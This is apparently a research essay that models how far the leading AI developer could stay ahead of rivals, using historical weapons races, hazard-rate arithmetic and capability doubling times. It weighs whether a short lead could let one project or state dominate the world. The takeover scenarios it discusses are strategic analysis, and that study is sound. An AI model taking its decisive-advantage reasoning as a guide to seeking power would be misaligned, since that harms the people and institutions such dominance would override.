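None of the six gaps is independent, because each follower knew of the leader's success before finishing. The fission gap is the least suitable for estimating an independent one. Klaus Fuchs and other spies in the Manhattan Project gave the Soviet Union details of the American design, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed it. Kokotajlo (2019) points out in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that the Soviet Union still needed four more years. It would presumably have needed longer without the spies, so 49 months is best treated as a minimum for the independent gap.

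Espionage is less of a problem for the fusion bomb. Fuchs passed on early American ideas, but the British arrested him in February 1950, about a year before the Americans found the design that worked.

The copying in these cases is a reason to use them to forecast AI lags, since AI followers copy too. The historical lags already include the effect of copying, so shortening them further for ordinary imitation would count that effect twice.

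The table does need a correction for races that one side never finished. The United States landed people on the Moon in July 1969. The Soviet Union suspended work on its own lunar rocket in May 1974, 58 months later, after four failed launches. Under a constant hazard rate, the best estimate of the mean wait is the total time that followers spent trying, divided by the number of times they succeeded:

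(49 + 36 + 4 + 1 + 4 + 60 + 58) / 6 = 35 months

A single rival would therefore take about three years on average. This estimate rests on only six successes, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 18 months to eight years.

### How more rivals shorten the gap

The Cold War races mostly had one serious follower, while AI has several. Suppose *n* equal developers are working on the same problem, each with a hazard rate of *h*. Once *k* of them have finished, *n* − *k* are still working, and their combined hazard rate is (*n* − *k*)*h*. The mean time from the *k*-th to finish to the next is therefore

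1 / ((*n* − *k*)*h*)

For five developers who would each take three years on average, *h* is one-third per year.

| Interval | Developers still working | Mean length |
|---|---|---|
| Start to first | 5 | 7 months |
| First to second | 4 | 9 months |
| Second to third | 3 | 12 months |
| Third to fourth | 2 | 18 months |
| Fourth to fifth | 1 | 36 months |

On average, the last developer finishes more than six years after the first, even though all five are equally capable. A long lag is therefore weak evidence that a developer is less capable. The gap between the first and second developers also varies widely by chance. If the mean is nine months, one gap in ten would be shorter than a month and one in ten longer than 21 months.

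Bostrom's dates for the fission bomb show a similar pattern. The first six countries to test one did so in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960, 1964 and 1974, so the gaps were 4, 3, 8, 4 and 10 years. But these countries were far from equal and started at different times, which could also explain why the later gaps were longer.

Assuming a constant hazard rate may exaggerate the role of luck in AI development. If developers improve their models steadily, their finishing times might cluster around an average, as in a normal distribution. Bostrom notes that adding competitors then shrinks the leader's margin very slowly. With a standard deviation of six months, the mean gap between first and second is 4.0 months for five developers and 3.2 months for ten. Under the constant-rate model above, going from five developers to ten would cut the mean gap from nine months to four.

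### Shared inputs, copying and secrecy

The formula assumes that developers finish independently of one another, but AI companies often wait for the same things, such as a new generation of chips. Suppose all five companies wait two years for chips that reach them at the same time, and each then needs another year on average. Each company still takes three years on average, but the mean gap between first and second falls from nine months to three.

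Copying shortens the lag further, but only after the follower learns something. If the followers' combined mean wait is *A* before the leader's result gets out and *B* afterwards, and the disclosure delay is *T*, the mean lag is

*A*(1 − exp(−*T*/*A*)) + *B* exp(−*T*/*A*)

If *A* is nine months and *B* is three months, a leader who keeps the result secret for three months has a mean lead of 4.7 months. Keeping it secret for a year raises the mean lead to 7.4 months.

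AI may also be unusually easy to copy, because a model can help build its successor. In an online post, Parker Whitfill imagines that OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A rival could use GPT-8 to train GPT-9, having spent far less on research. People who replied suggested that OpenAI could keep its best models for its own use and sell weaker ones, though a rival might still steal the best ones. Holding back the best models seems a good answer to Whitfill as long as the leader can afford to give up the sales.

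Unequal computing power can lengthen the lag. Suppose each company's hazard rate is proportional to its computing power, and one of the five has half the total while the other four share the rest equally. If the large company finishes first, the mean wait for the next is 14 months, compared with nine when all five have equal computing power.

The lead may also grow by itself. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models two competing economies whose technology gap can close or widen. At the fastest catch-up rate Sytsma considers, the gap halves in about 28 months if nothing else affects it. At the other extreme, it doubles in about 17 months.

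The doubling case relies on three assumptions. AI that automates research makes software progress four times as fast, half of that progress improves the quality of the technology, and a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader. Multiplying these together gives the gap's growth rate:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 0.53 per year

The 1.4 is the current yearly growth rate of software progress, and Sytsma rounds the result to 0.5. Some evidence supports the half, but he chose the quarter for simplicity. If rivals could copy everything, the leader would keep none of the extra speed, and this source of growth would disappear.

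A leader can also pull further ahead without self-improving AI. In Sytsma's model, wider use of AI produces data that improves the technology and income that pays for more hardware. He simulated leads of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months and found that some faded while others grew into lasting dominance. The share of simulations that ended in dominance can't be treated as the probability of dominance, because he had no evidence for several of the ranges he drew his inputs from.

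### Converting months into capability

A lead of six months is worth more when AI is improving quickly. If the leader is *L* months ahead and capability doubles every *D* months, the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*)

| Lead | *D* = 6 months | *D* = 3.6 months | *D* = 2 months | *D* = 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 6 months | 2 | 3.2 | 8 | 64 |
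| 12 months | 4 | 10 | 64 | 4,096 |

*D* depends on what is doubling. Sytsma cites an estimate that software improvements have recently been equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, and that automated research could shorten this to one or two months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives an earlier trend in which the length of task that AI can complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, puts the newer trend at about tenfold growth a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months.

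These factors aren't interchangeable, because a model that can complete tasks twice as long may have needed more or less than twice the computing power. Six months of progress is about seven points on Epoch AI's general index, but a difference in points can't be read as a multiple of capability.

If *D* changes during the lead, the total number of doublings is the sum of the doublings in each stage. For example, three months at *D* = 6 is half a doubling and three months at *D* = 2 is one and a half, which makes two doublings, or a factor of 4.

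The speed-up could be much greater if AI took over all AI research, a scenario that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Progress would accelerate if the growing research workforce outweighed the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, which happens when the returns to research effort are above 1. The paper cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months, and a one-month lead would then represent as much progress as a ten-month lead does today.

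Several things could slow AI development. Chan and colleagues report that experiments may need more computing power as models grow, but that the evidence is mixed. Large training runs can also take three months or more, which might prevent a new model from immediately helping to build the next one.

### Whether a short lead could be decisive

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one project dominate the world. He argues that the chance of a project gaining one depends on how long AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it. If this takes weeks, the first project will probably finish before the next one starts, but if it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time.

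Bostrom gives an example of a change of intermediate length, which takes a year, with the leader six months ahead. Each project's AI does most of the work of improving itself after nine months and is far beyond humans three months later. The leader finishes in month 12, three months before the follower's AI takes over its own improvement. A six-month lead could therefore be decisive even if the projects overlap.

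The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects a more gradual change. In a 2018 essay, he argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one with almost as much effect on the world. The company with the best system would then face rivals with systems nearly as good, in a world that AI had already changed. He expected the economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

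Christiano also doubted that a small team could overtake everyone else. In an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter (KatjaGrace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*), he wrote that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still produce only a modest fraction of world output even if its productivity rose 10,000-fold. He accepted that very fast changes could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if the changes came as a surprise.

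A 10,000-fold advantage is about 13 doublings. Even if productivity rose as fast as capability, a developer would need a lead of about 80 months at *D* = 6, 27 months at *D* = 2, or eight months if progress were ten times as fast as at *D* = 6. A company with a budget of 100 billion dollars would need only a hundredfold advantage, and so half the lead in each case. Christiano's objection is therefore strong at today's speed of progress but much weaker after a large acceleration.

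Kokotajlo tried to show that a modest lead could be decisive even if Christiano was right about gradual change. He started from Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. His argument had three steps:

1. At several times in the past 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. New warships, for instance, could destroy entire fleets of the old kind.
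2. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years is worth as much as those 30 years.
3. A lead of about a year is normal for a large technology project, and a secretive one could keep or extend it.

He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30 per cent or more. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a similar comparison in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, citing the 1991 Gulf War as an example of a technological lead of 20 to 30 years proving decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his view that a lead of "mere months" could be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion.

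Kokotajlo's numbers are slightly off. In his scenario the lead narrows to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months would equal 5 to 50 years. It would equal his 30 years only if progress were 60 times as fast.

He later found a more serious mistake himself, which he describes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a follower gains 100 ideas a year, a leader with 100 secret ideas is a year ahead. If the follower starts gaining 1,000 a year, the same 100 ideas put the leader only five weeks ahead.

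Kokotajlo compares the developers to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. The same happens with developers who keep all their discoveries secret. If 90 per cent of a developer's progress comes from public discoveries, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the lead in time shrinks greatly.

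The dispute therefore depends largely on what happens to the lag as AI speeds up. If progress is mostly private, *L* stays the same while *D* falls, so a six-month lead grows from a factor of 2 to 8 or more as *D* drops from six months to two or less. If progress is mostly public, *L* falls along with *D*, and if both fall from six months to two, the lead is still worth a factor of 2.

More recent work disagrees about which is likelier. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that AI leads erode quickly, partly because the cost of using a model of a given ability fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. This makes it much cheaper for followers to match an old model, but it doesn't show that they are getting closer to the newest one. Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, for example in cyber operations, though they expect the spread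 of technology to help preserve checks on power. They note that companies use new systems internally first, which is a reason to expect more progress to be private in future.

Even a large lead in capability might not be militarily decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that an AI able to defeat rivals who have today's systems might not defeat rivals who are only slightly behind. It adds that military strength may still depend on large numbers of weapons such as drones. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that the leader would also have to prevent a nuclear power from retaliating. This would be hard, since a few surviving missiles could be enough to deter an attack.

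The American lead in nuclear weapons lasted 49 months and did not bring world domination. In the 2014 reading group, one participant thought the United States could have achieved it by attacking Soviet cities while it alone had the bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42, so the loss of a few cities would not have defeated it. A leader may therefore be unable or unwilling to use its advantage, but we can't tell which was true of the United States.

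Rivals might also act before the leader does. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* suggests that if the United States were about to build a superintelligent AI three months before China, China might consider attacking American data centres. Even a lead too short to be decisive could therefore be dangerous, because the follower has to choose whether to attack before it knows how much the lead matters.

Christiano has since agreed that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to win a war, while Kokotajlo has conceded that leads in time tend to shrink as progress speeds up. A lead of a few months seems unlikely to be decisive at the present rate of progress, but it could become so if the doubling time fell to a month or less and the leader kept most of its advances secret.

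### A worked estimate

Suppose that one company has a model that can, for the first time, complete a month-long research project unaided. The aim is to estimate how long it will be before a second company has a model that can do the same, counting from internal dates. The estimate assumes the following:

1. A single rival would take three years on average, as in the corrected table of state projects.
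2. Those projects already include ordinary copying, so the estimate makes no further reduction for it.
3. Three to five companies are roughly level.
4. Each follower has a constant hazard rate.
5. Shared inputs such as chips account for either two-thirds of the three years or none of them.

Three scenarios cover these possibilities.

| Scenario | Calculation | Mean lag |
|---|---|---|
| Five level companies, two-thirds shared | 36 / 4 / 3 | 3 months |
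| Three level companies, two-thirds shared | 36 / 2 / 3 | 6 months |
| Four level companies, nothing shared | 36 / 3 | 12 months |

With equal weight on each scenario, the median lag is four months and the 80 per cent range runs from 17 days to 17 months.

The closest measured lags are the 104 and 16 days between OpenAI and Google on Epoch AI's index. Lags this short are most likely in the first scenario. Reweighting the scenarios by how well each predicts the two lags (Bayes' rule) gives weights of 61, 29 and 10 per cent. The median falls to just under three months, and the range becomes 12 days to 11 months. Two lags from the same pair of companies are little evidence, so it seems reasonable to round the range to between two weeks and a year.

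The lag of Chinese developers is a rougher check, because they trail a group of American companies, not just one. In the first scenario, the third company would be seven months behind the leader on average and the fourth 13 months. Epoch AI's figures for Chinese models are similar, with an average lag of seven months and a range of 4 to 14. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has almost closed, so the choice of test could change this comparison by several months.

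These checks use release dates, but the forecast is about internal dates. If the leader kept its model secret and used it for its own research, the third scenario should get much more weight. That scenario alone gives a median lag of eight months, with an 80 per cent range from about five weeks to 28 months.

At *D* = 6, a lag of three months, the central estimate, corresponds to a 1.4-fold difference in capability, and a lag of a year corresponds to a 4-fold difference. At *D* = 2, the differences are 2.8-fold and 64-fold.
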